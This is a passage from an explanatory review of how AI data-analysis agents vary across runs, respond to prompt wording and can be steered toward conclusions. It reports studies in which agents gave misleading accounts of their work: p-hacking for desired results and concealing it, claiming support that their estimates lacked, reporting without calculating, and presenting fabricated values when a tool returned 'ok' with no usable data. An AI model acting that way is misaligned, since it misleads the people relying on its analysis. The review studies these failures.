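| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Large, default | 0.16 | 1.13 |
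| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.10 | 2.00 |

A coefficient of 2 is the highest possible with five runs, and it means that only one run scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort therefore found at least one culprit in just 4 of its 20 runs. More effort made GPT-5.4 much better and steadier, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse and less steady. A low coefficient can also reflect consistent failure. GPT-5.4 mini at low effort had a coefficient of 0.50 mainly because it nearly always scored zero, and the researchers set the coefficient to 0 whenever all five runs scored zero.

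Fainter traces of the bad goods lowered the average score across all configurations from 0.41 to 0.23, but extra summary tables and a less ambiguous prompt left it almost unchanged. For most configurations, Łabędzki and colleagues consider variation between runs under the same condition a larger problem than differences between conditions. Some runs got perfect scores, so the answer could be found, but the others pursued unproductive lines of analysis. Five runs are few for estimating variation, and this was one simulated business problem. Still, anyone who judged GPT-5.4 at low effort by one good run would have badly overestimated it.

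### What a plain rerun is for

When identical runs give different results, comparing single runs can easily mislead. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six pairings of a coding agent with a model, scoring how well the results predicted new data on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six averages were within 0.0095 of one another, while the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107. A ranking based on one run of each pairing would therefore have been mostly luck.

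The remedy is a rerun baseline, which measures how often the result changes when everything else stays the same. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, used one to test whether AI summaries alter investment judgements. They took 300 management discussions from the quarterly reports of large US companies and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified each document as pointing to a falling, steady or rising share price, then did the same for a 20-point summary of it by GPT-5.4 mini.

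| What the model read the second time | Judgements changed, reports | Judgements changed, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The same full text | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| The AI summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |

The second row alone would make the summaries seem responsible for every changed judgement. Subtracting the first row suggests that their effect on the reports is closer to 22 percentage points than 33, which is still large. Any change of label counts, including one from steady to rising, so not all of these are reversals from buying to selling. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text before comparing, which probably removed some of the noise. Two single readings of the same full text disagreed more often, on about 16% of the reports and 15% of the calls.

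The summaries of the reports tended to keep headline results and lose the caveats around them. When the researchers added missing caveats and comparisons back to the summaries that had changed a judgement, 37% of the original judgements returned. As a control, they added random or routine facts from the same report instead, which restored 16 to 19%. Only about half of the 37% was therefore due to the caveats and comparisons themselves.

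The manager faces the same difficulty whenever she edits her standing instructions. If her agent names South in 70% of runs and North in the rest, two runs with identical instructions will disagree 42% of the time. If she adds "answer briefly" and the answer switches from South to North, she may blame the new sentence, although the switch could easily have happened without it. To learn whether the wording matters, she has to run both versions several times and check whether the share of runs naming South differs more between the versions than between batches of runs with the same wording.

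## How much does the result change when only the wording changes?

Before the manager compares batches of runs, she has to check that her two wordings mean the same thing. Suppose she replaces "Which region has grown most?" with "Which region has grown fastest?" and the answer switches from South to North. "Fastest" refers to the growth rate, where North leads, so the agent has correctly answered a more specific question. If she instead writes "Which region shows the most growth?", the question could still mean either amount or rate, so the new wording doesn't justify a switch.

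Prompt sensitivity means that the result changes when the wording or layout changes but the meaning doesn't. Rewording the question with "shows the most growth" can reveal it, but "grown fastest" can't, because that changes the meaning. A prompt that favours a conclusion, such as "Show that North has grown most", isn't a paraphrase either. A true paraphrase should leave the share of runs that name South roughly unchanged.

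A prompt that leaves choices open can be more sensitive to paraphrase. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, the bare prompts averaged 44% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 14 points between prompts. The fuller prompts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. This was one of the clearest cases, and the fuller prompts did worse on a task of sorting news articles. The result still fits Yang and colleagues' finding that underspecified prompts are more fragile.

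### How to measure prompt sensitivity

Suppose the manager asks whether South's growth is slowing. She tries three wordings with the same meaning and runs each one ten times. The agent answers "yes" nine times with the first wording, six times with the second and three times with the third.

The simplest measure is the gap between the highest and lowest result, here 60 percentage points. Studies with a known correct answer usually give the gap in accuracy between the best and worst wording. One odd wording can determine this figure. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator between example questions in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from history to mathematics, GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", a gap of 46 points. But its average across all separators was 69%, with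 a standard deviation of about 9 points, so most separators gave much higher accuracy than "?".

Another measure is how often two runs give the same answer. In the manager's example, they do so 46% of the time when the wordings differ and 64% of the time when the wording is the same, so most of the disagreement would occur even without a change in wording.

Splitting the variance separates the effect of wording from this background. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of a set of answers is the share of "yes" multiplied by the share of "no".

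| Wording | "Yes" in ten runs | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from the overall average of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Second | 6 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Average | 6 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Across all 30 runs, 60% of the answers are "yes", so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between wordings account for 0.06 of this, or a quarter. The remaining 0.18 is variation between runs with the same wording.

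This estimate is very uncertain because each wording was run only ten times. If one run of the first wording and one of the third had gone the other way, the counts could have been 8, 6 and 4, and the share due to wording would be 11%. With counts of 10, 6 and 2, it would be 44%. If the wording made no difference, counts at least as uneven as the observed ones would still occur about 3% of the time. So the wording probably matters here, but 30 runs are too few to estimate how much.

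### Typing errors, stray characters and paraphrases

Early studies focused on layout. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing separators, spacing and capital letters could shift accuracy by up to 76 points. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis that reviews this literature, Sadrieh (2026) also describes a 2024 study in which Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) proposed an index of prompt sensitivity and noted that announcements of widely used models often gave no information about it.

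These studies mostly used models that are now old. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, which first appeared in March 2026, tested whether newer models have the same problem. They took questions from well-known tests and altered them in four ways:

- They damaged words with typing errors, extra spaces, or splits and merges.
- They padded the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends.
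- They added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- They had GPT-4o paraphrase the question.

An altered question counted as equivalent if the correct answer stayed the same and no necessary information was missing. GPT-5 checked 2,400 of the riskiest alterations and found five that failed this test. Its judgements agreed with human annotators' in 94% of cases.

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

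| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, comes from a small model whose prompts had stray characters at both ends. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU from typing errors alone, even though the standard setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error, far more than most people make. But losses can add up. Qwen 3 8B lost as much as 45% on MMLU when Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations to the same questions.

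The paraphrase column is the most relevant to someone writing instructions, and its results are reassuring for every model except GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in ordinary use. However, Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising the language, which a manager rewriting her own question in a hurry won't necessarily do.

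Romanou and colleagues also split the variance, but they separated differences between questions, such as difficulty, from changes in the result for the same question. Changes for the same question made up about half of the variance for most downloadable models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so these shares include any variation that a plain rerun would have produced, and they treat the shares as upper limits on the effect of wording.

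### Close judgements

Sentence structure had a much larger effect in a study whose question had no correct answer. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026) studied annotation, the use of a model to label texts for research. They gave the model the same two business descriptions each time and asked it to judge, from an investor's viewpoint, which business was more likely to succeed. The model could reply only "A" or "B". They compared the original question with four rewordings and ran each version 20 times.

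Restructuring the clauses gave results 8 to 28 percentage points away from those of the other wordings. Turning verbs into nouns, as in "likelihood of success", shifted the result by 16.5 points from the original. Synonyms shifted it by only 3 points (p = 0.82), which is no evidence of an effect. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a similar pattern in medical questions, where models performed better with synonyms than with reordered sentences. This is weak support because the general-purpose models tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old.

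Camuffo and colleagues' summary gives a range of 12 to 85 points for "minor design choices", but much of that range doesn't come from paraphrasing. The 85-point difference is between prompting for a founder's view and prompting for an environmental activist's. These are different questions, and a person might well answer them differently too.

The study also provides a rough baseline for how much results vary when the wording stays the same. Over 100 identical requests, the probability that GPT-4o gave to business A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The wording results are averages of 20 runs, so this variation can't easily explain a shift of 28 points. The study is also limited because all the results come from a single pair of descriptions.

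Paraphrases lowered most models' scores in Brittlebench by less than a point. One likely reason restructuring mattered so much more here is that the choice between the two businesses was close. If a model gives "A" a probability of 55%, a small shift caused by the wording can make "B" the more likely answer. The same shift from 99% would leave "A" well ahead. Many exam questions have an answer that a strong model finds obvious, while questions such as "Is South's growth slowing?" can be close.

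The other reason is that averages hide changes that cancel out. If a new wording turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. Sadrieh found this kind of effect in four models. On average, 54% of the variability in individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. A single wording was rarely the best or worst for all examples, so the manager can't expect one phrasing to be safe for every question.

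### Wordings that go with steadier results

Some features of a prompt seem to help in general. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving puzzles and writing stories, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times. This gave 132,000 versions, including the originals. One model answered them all and another scored the answers from 1 to 100.

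Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less between versions. Xie and colleagues call this a "scaling law", but it is partly to be expected, because scores near the top of a scale that ends at 100 have little room to vary. The more useful finding is that instructions with high, stable scores more often contained specialist terms, such as "algorithm" or "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast" or a request for a step-by-step explanation. For example, Xie and colleagues prefer "Validate function parameters" to the vague "Check the inputs".

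They then had a program add such terms and directions to other prompts. In code writing, the standard deviation fell by 40.7% and the average score rose. The standard deviation also fell in the other five areas they tested, but the quality of creative writing and health answers dropped slightly.

These results partly reflect changes to the prompts' content, not just their wording. Some of the ten rewrites added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer, so they weren't true paraphrases. The improved prompts also settled choices that the originals had left open, which made the answers more alike. In one example, a request to sort a list became a request to sort it using a particular method, QuickSort. The same would happen if the manager replaced "Tell me about regional growth" with "Calculate each region's percentage growth in net sales from the first year to the second."

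The distinction may not matter much to her, because she wants steady results whatever the cause. But specialist terms have specific meanings, and a person without statistical training may choose one that doesn't mean what they intend. If she asks which regions had "significant" growth, she probably means large growth. An agent could reasonably run a statistical test instead, and do so in every run.

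### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring has led researchers to overestimate how sensitive models are to prompt wording. Some scoring programs look for an exact answer in the model's text. Others ignore the text and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a program of the first kind can mark a correct answer as wrong, which lowers the model's score even though only the form of its answer has changed.

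Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. They scored the replies in the usual way, then had another model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the scores came from the other model's judgments. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little with the wording under both methods.

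This is strong evidence about average scores but weaker evidence about single answers, as Hua and colleagues' human check shows. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues consider this high agreement, but for the other 27%, at least one version changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, the replies were all correct or all wrong for only 52%. The manager has one question and one answer, so these figures are more relevant to her than the half-point standard deviation.

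The objection applies most to the formatting studies, because many of them used rigid scoring. Pecher and colleagues tested how well the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B could tell positive from negative reviews when given bare prompts. It scored 4% when the scoring program searched its text for a label, and 69% when they compared the probabilities of the labels instead. The model often wrote something other than a label, so the 4% is a poor measure of its ability to judge a review.

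Formatting may explain some of the 21-point loss in Brittlebench. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, and stray quotation marks could well disturb the form of a reply. Formatting is much less of a concern in the annotation study, because the model could reply only "A" or "B", and Camuffo and colleagues measured how often it chose each one without marking any answer as wrong. However, the forced choice also ruled out "too close to call", which might have been the most stable answer.

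The reduction in spread that Xie and colleagues found also holds under a less rigid measure. The spread fell by 40.7% when they scored answers by word overlap with a reference text, and by 40.4% when a model judged the quality of the answers.

Whether rigid scoring is fair depends on who or what reads the agent's output. If another program reads it, for example to fill in a dashboard, a reply in the wrong format is a real failure. But if the manager reads the report herself, it doesn't matter whether it says "North" or "the northern region".

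### What carries over to agents that run code

Most of these results come from models that picked an option or a label. An agent that analyses data makes many similar choices before it calculates anything, such as which column, period and rows to use. Suppose the manager's original wording gives the column "net_sales" a 40% probability of being chosen, and a paraphrase raises it to 55%. Most runs will now use that column, whereas before most used something else. Once the agent has written the program, the total no longer depends on her wording. Rewording a question will therefore probably make the result jump between a few distinct values, similar to the clusters that Cui and Alexander found across identical runs.

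An agent also has information that a model answering an exam question lacks, such as column names and error messages. Extra reasoning alone may not help much, though. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning before answering, the loss from damaged words fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

A few studies have reworded the prompts of working agents. *KairosAgent* (2026) rephrased a forecasting agent's instructions for using its tools. The agent's accuracy in reasoning about the shape of a data series changed by at most 1.95 points, rising in two subject areas and falling in the third. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reworded a request to consider multiple approaches. Every version made the agents reason more, from 3 times the normal amount with a concise wording to 6.7 times with a wordy one. These figures measure effort, and more effort doesn't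 necessarily make an answer more accurate.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) reports the largest changes, in agents that could read files but had no definite task. A Llama model produced some work in 53% of its runs under the original prompt and in 80 to 100% under two rewordings with the same meaning. In one scenario, a Qwen model wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. These percentages are rough because each rewording had only ten runs, but a change from 0 to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance.

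The agents with precise instructions were therefore more consistent, at least in what they did. None of these studies reworded a question about a table and compared the figures that an agent's code returned, so the size of the effect on the manager's growth rates is unknown. The choices her question leaves open are probably the bigger risk, since an ambiguous term, like "volume" in Gao and Xiao's study, can produce different results even when the wording stays the same. If her standing instructions define growth as the percentage change in net sales, "grown most" and "shows the most growth" should lead the agent to the same calculation.

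## Can the prompt push the agent towards a conclusion?

A prompt can define growth precisely and still favour one answer. For example, the manager might have to defend her advertising budget and ask the agent to "find evidence that advertising raises sales". The agent can comply without inventing anything, because most analyses leave several reasonable ways to handle the data, which may lead to different conclusions.

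### How one dataset can support different answers

In the eight-shop example, the link between advertising and growth depended on Shop H. If H is a new flagship store, an analyst can reasonably leave it out as untypical or keep it in because it is one of the company's shops.

The choice of covariates, the other factors an analysis takes into account, can matter just as much. Suppose city shops grow by 8% and village shops by 2%, whether or not they advertise. Four of the five city shops advertise, but only one of the five village shops does. The advertisers then average 6.8% growth and the others 3.2%, but the difference disappears once the analysis compares city shops with city shops and village shops with village shops. Including location as a covariate therefore prevents a mistake. Including the number of visitors, however, could hide a real effect, because advertising works partly by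 bringing people in.

Human experts disagree over such choices too. In a 2018 study, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, report that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, which for a rare event like a red card means from about 11% less likely to nearly three times as likely. The spread came from how each team set up the problem, including which covariates it considered relevant and what type of model it fitted. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain it. Nobody knows the true answer, so the study can't show which teams were right.

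Those teams each chose an analysis independently. The danger is greater with p-hacking, where someone tries several analyses and reports only the one that gives the result they want. If there is no relationship in the data, a single test has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is usually lower, but it rises with each attempt.

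A request can prompt such a search without naming a conclusion. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). This is one person's illustration, but testing many pairs can produce chance findings in any dataset. A table with ten columns has 45 pairs, and about two of them would be significant by chance.

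### Five framings of the same analysis

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how far a prompt can steer these choices. They used the red-card data, a trial of whether AI help makes programmers slower, and US election surveys. The survey hypothesis was that people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B were each run on every dataset. Each agent could run code and chose its own data cleaning, covariates and statistical model. Every prompt specified the quantity to estimate, so runs couldn't disagree because they measured different things, as runs in Gao and Xiao's study did with "volume". The agent then had to state whether its analysis supported the hypothesis, and inconclusive results counted as "not supported".

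The prompts differed in their framing. A second AI system, the auditor, then reviewed all 4,946 runs and excluded those with serious faults, which left 3,303.

| Framing | What the prompt conveyed | Excluded, all four models | Excluded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Excluded, Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | No expectation | 23% | 5% | 29% |
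| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true, and a journal article depends on it | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the defensible analysis that supports the hypothesis best | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but conceal it in the report and succeed by any means | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was much higher under the strongest framing than under the sceptical one. The gap was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Support rose for all four models. In the red-card and programming data, the confirmation-seeking runs also reported lower p-values, so the framing changed the analyses as well as the wording of the conclusions.

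Merely stating an expectation had far less effect. Bertran and colleagues describe the difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic framings as modest. This comparison is more relevant to the manager, who might well write "we're confident that advertising works" but is unlikely to order an exhaustive search and tell the agent to hide it. However, the enthusiastic prompt kept all of the neutral prompt's demands for rigour, including that the agent document its choices and justify its conclusion. An end-user builder's instructions may not include such demands, in which case an expectation might have more influence.

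The runs disagreed even when the prompt's wording was neutral. In the election surveys, estimates from valid runs ranged from negative to positive, much as human teams' estimates do in similar studies.

### What the auditor can establish

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions to act as a critical journal reviewer. It received the full record of each run, including the code and its output, so it could compare the reported figures with the calculations. In early trials, some agents had written confident reports without calculating anything, and others had repeated the published red-card findings from memory.

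The auditor could also recognise a search for favourable results when the search was in the record, which explains why it excluded so many confirmation-seeking runs. But the runs that passed still leaned towards the hypothesis, though less strongly. An agent can use a sound method and report it accurately, but have chosen it because it gave the desired answer. An auditor that checks one run at a time also cannot detect that a user ran the agent twenty times and kept the best result.

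Another reason for caution is that the auditor is itself a language model and may share blind spots with the agents it reviews. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test, and it excluded only 18% of its own runs, the lowest rate of the four. Those runs may have been better, but leniency towards a familiar style could also explain the low rate. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that how best to evaluate such auditors is an open question.

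The auditor also didn't reliably catch some simple errors. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent reported support for the hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. The researchers corrected these with a fixed rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. A person can make the same comparison without any statistics.

### Beliefs, instructions and requests for significance

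Newer agents show a similar difference between the effects of a stated belief and an instruction. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, compares Claude Code and Codex with 20 human teams and describes two further experiments. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT 5.5, with 20 runs under each condition.

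| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent is a social scientist who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Choose the defensible result that best fits the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The changes in the second row are small enough to be due to chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest effect. Some individual runs are less reassuring. In one, Claude Code wrote in its plan that it expected the hypothesis to be supported and had therefore designed a test better able to detect an effect. In another, the plan set an easier standard for support than the plan from the matching neutral prompt, and the run met it with a p-value of exactly 0.050.

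The instruction to choose changed Claude Code's conclusions far more than its estimates. Across its runs, the average share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. With the instruction, Claude Code claimed support for the hypothesis in nine in ten reports, although about three-quarters of the estimates behind them didn't significantly favour it. A reader could notice this mismatch from the full set of estimates but not from the summary alone. In Bertran and colleagues' study the p-values changed too, perhaps because their prompt required an exhaustive search, while Alizadeh and colleagues' prompt asked only for a selection.

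Asking openly for a significant result seems to work less well than asking indirectly. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) summarise an experiment by Asher and colleagues, who gave two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The prompts combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure. Both agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one specification after another and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open.

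This may help explain why Bertran and colleagues' agents complied. Their confirmation-seeking prompt described the task as a "stress test" of how strongly the data could support the hypothesis, which sounds like legitimate research. The studies also used different models, so the wording may not be the only reason. Still, an agent's refusal to "get me a significant result" does little to protect a manager who asks for "the highest growth rate the data can justify". Her request sounds reasonable, and she may present that highest estimate as the growth rate.

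A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to steer. Allen and Peterson gave 14 models simulated data on prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger, with a known true effect. The models that were most often right under neutral wording often changed their conclusions the most when the prompt hinted at a desired outcome. The large difference between Claude Code and Codex also supports this, since a builder could hardly have predicted it from general test scores.

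### Pressure to criticise

A prompt can also push the agent to reject a sound result. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of made-up studies and asked for a report. They combined four types of data with four framings and collected 30 responses for each combination. A second model judged whether each report's conclusion differed from the correct one.

| What the data contained | Neutral | "Completely honest" | Look for significance | "Brutally critical" |
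|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with enough data to tell | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, with too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the prompt called for brutal criticism, the model cast doubt on a strong and consistent effect in almost every response. For example, it cited the sample size or called the effects suspiciously uniform. A manager who asks the agent for harsh criticism of a result as a safety check may therefore get a list of objections even when the result is sound.

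Surprisingly, most of the reports behind the 100% in the bottom row didn't claim a positive effect, even though the prompt asked for the strongest case for one. Their error was to state confidently that there was no effect, when the study was too small to tell. Balani and Panda attribute nearly all of the errors to the combinations with 100% and 97%, but the 70% is also large.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the model worked from a summary and ran no analysis, each type of data had only one summary, and the judge was also a language model. In many responses, the judge marked the conclusion as wrong but also marked the change as one of tone only, a label meant for reports with the right conclusion. But such inconsistencies alone can't explain the large contrast with neutral wording, where only one of the 120 responses reached a wrong conclusion.

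### What the word "expert" adds

Guides to prompting often recommend giving the model a role. All five of Bertran and colleagues' prompts described the agent as an expert statistician with a PhD who valued rigour and transparency. The agents still searched for favourable results when the rest of the prompt told them to.

Mikio Braun's *Making a Coding Agent Say No* describes a small trial from March 2026 that compares role lines directly. Braun built an agent from the model GLM-4.7, a single tool for running commands and a short prompt. He gave it a file of invented sales and told it that investors wanted a projection for the coming year. The file has 15 sales over nine days (Braun refers to nine data points), which is too little data for an annual forecast.

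The agent projected sales of $131,054 and described strong upward momentum when the prompt gave it the role of "expert programmer". When Braun changed only the role, to "expert data scientist", the agent still produced a forecast but warned about the limited data more often.

Specific instructions changed the agent's answer more. When Braun told the agent to check the sample size and consider alternative explanations, it gave two projections. One assumed that average daily sales would stay the same and came to $109,318. The other extended the nine-day trend for a year and came to $2,171,604, which the agent labelled highly speculative. Braun then replaced those instructions with ones that made the agent responsible for judging whether the question made sense and told it to push back on premature requests. This time the agent wrote that it could not responsibly provide a meaningful projection,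 asked for at least six months of data, and offered $109,000 only as a rough estimate.

Braun tested only one model on one file, and he doesn't report how many times he ran each prompt. As in the larger studies, though, an instruction about what to do had more effect than a description of who the agent was. Permission to object also has a drawback, because, as Braun points out, nobody wants that much scepticism in response to every request.

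### "Find evidence that", "show how" and their neutral forms

When the manager asks for evidence that advertising raises sales, the agent can pick four of her eight shops. Shops C, D, F and H spent 3, 4, 6 and 40 thousand on advertising, and their sales grew by 1%, 5%, 7% and 30%. Every figure is correct, and growth rises with spending. If she had asked for evidence that advertising doesn't work, the agent could have picked shops B, D and G, which spent 2, 4 and 7 thousand and grew by 6%, 5% and 3%.

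*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes this kind of selection as the main difference between sycophancy, an AI's tendency to go along with its user, and inventing facts. In the paper's mathematical model, a user who receives examples chosen to fit a hypothesis treats them as ordinary evidence. The user reasons soundly from a biased sample, and so is likely to grow more confident in a wrong belief.

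"Show how" goes further, because it takes the conclusion for granted and asks only for an explanation. In "Show how the discount raised sales", both the rise and its cause are already settled. The neutral form asks first whether anything happened:

| Leading request | What it assumes | Neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Find evidence that advertising raises sales growth | Only the supporting cases matter | How does sales growth vary with advertising across all the shops? Include the shops that don't fit the pattern. |
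| Show how the discount raised sales | Sales rose because of the discount | Did sales change after the discount began, compared with regions that had no discount? Could something else explain the difference? |
| Why is South slowing? | South is slowing | Has South's growth rate changed? If so, in which months and products? |
| Tear this result apart | The result is wrong | What do the data support, and what can't they settle? |

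None of the studies tested these rewordings. They are based on the findings that neutral requests produced few wrong conclusions in Balani and Panda's experiment and that instructions to search or select had a much larger effect.

Neutral wording won't help someone who keeps rewriting the question until they like the answer. The manager can do this unintentionally if she questions the wording only when the result disappoints her. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such a search could succeed when a model labels texts for research. In 94.4% of cases where there was no true difference between groups, at least one of their combinations of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. These figures measure how often a determined person could find a false result, not how often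 an ordinary user would.

Running the chosen prompt again may not expose the problem. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a setup picked for its result may well give the same result again. A record of the abandoned wordings would be more informative, and *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites Morris's argument that researchers should report their unsuccessful prompts for this reason.

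Builders can also put an expectation into the standing instructions with a line that looks like a harmless job description, such as "You help the marketing team show the value of its campaigns." The agent receives that line even when a colleague in finance, who may never have seen it, asks a neutral question about the same campaigns.

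## When do agents invent figures?

Inventing figures is a different problem from picking four convenient shops to support the manager's view, because the sales reported for those shops are real. Invented figures seem to be uncommon when the data are complete and the tools work. In the hospital study, nearly every number in the summaries matched the record of the run. The risk rises when something the agent needs is missing. The table lists six situations in which agents have reported unsupported figures, with an example of each from the manager's sales agent.

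| What happens | What the manager might read |
|---|---|
| The agent runs no calculation | A growth rate of 12% that appears in no document and no program's output |
| A tool returns nothing usable but reports success | "South had no refunds", when the refunds column failed to load |
| A tool returns only part of the data | A yearly total based on half of the rows |
| The code fails and the agent fills in values | A chart of monthly sales from a random-number generator |
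| The question assumes something that does not exist | Weekly growth rates, when the file has one row per month |
| The agent adds a number from memory | An "industry average" that nobody looked up |

Two studies measured how often agents give false answers when a tool returns nothing usable or only part of the data. For other situations, the evidence is mainly individual cases.

### The agent runs no calculation

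An agent without code execution can only guess at a growth rate that no document contains. Even with code execution, an agent may answer without calling any tool, as some did in Bertran and colleagues' early trials.

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe a case that is harder to spot. They catalogue 28 incidents from four of their own agent systems, which analyse climate and other Earth-science data. In one incident, an agent retrieved the same temperature data five times and computed nothing from them. A user who saw only a list of completed steps could easily have mistaken this for an analysis. The catalogue shows that such failures occur in working systems, but Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from it because it isn't a representative sample.

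### The tool reports success but returns nothing usable

A tool failure is signalled if the tool returns an error, such as a timeout. In an unsignalled failure, the tool returns a success status with an empty or unreadable value instead of the answer.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. Each question asked for one exact value from a fictional internal system, such as the balance of a bank account. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable, such as the status "ok" with a balance of "#Zx!!". Calling the tool again produced the same result, so the model could not find the value. The honest response was to report that the lookup had failed.

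The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now well behind the strongest models. A larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the responses. It marked a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it withheld the value for a false reason, such as a claim that the agent had no access to account balances. Across 688 questions, 14.10% of the responses were dishonest, and nearly all of these presented a value. The rate varied widely with the type of failure:

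| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" | Success | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | Success | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| Data that broke off before the requested value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
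| A timeout | Error | 0% |

The model therefore handled failures honestly when the tool return flagged them, but went wrong when a return was marked "ok" and contained no answer.

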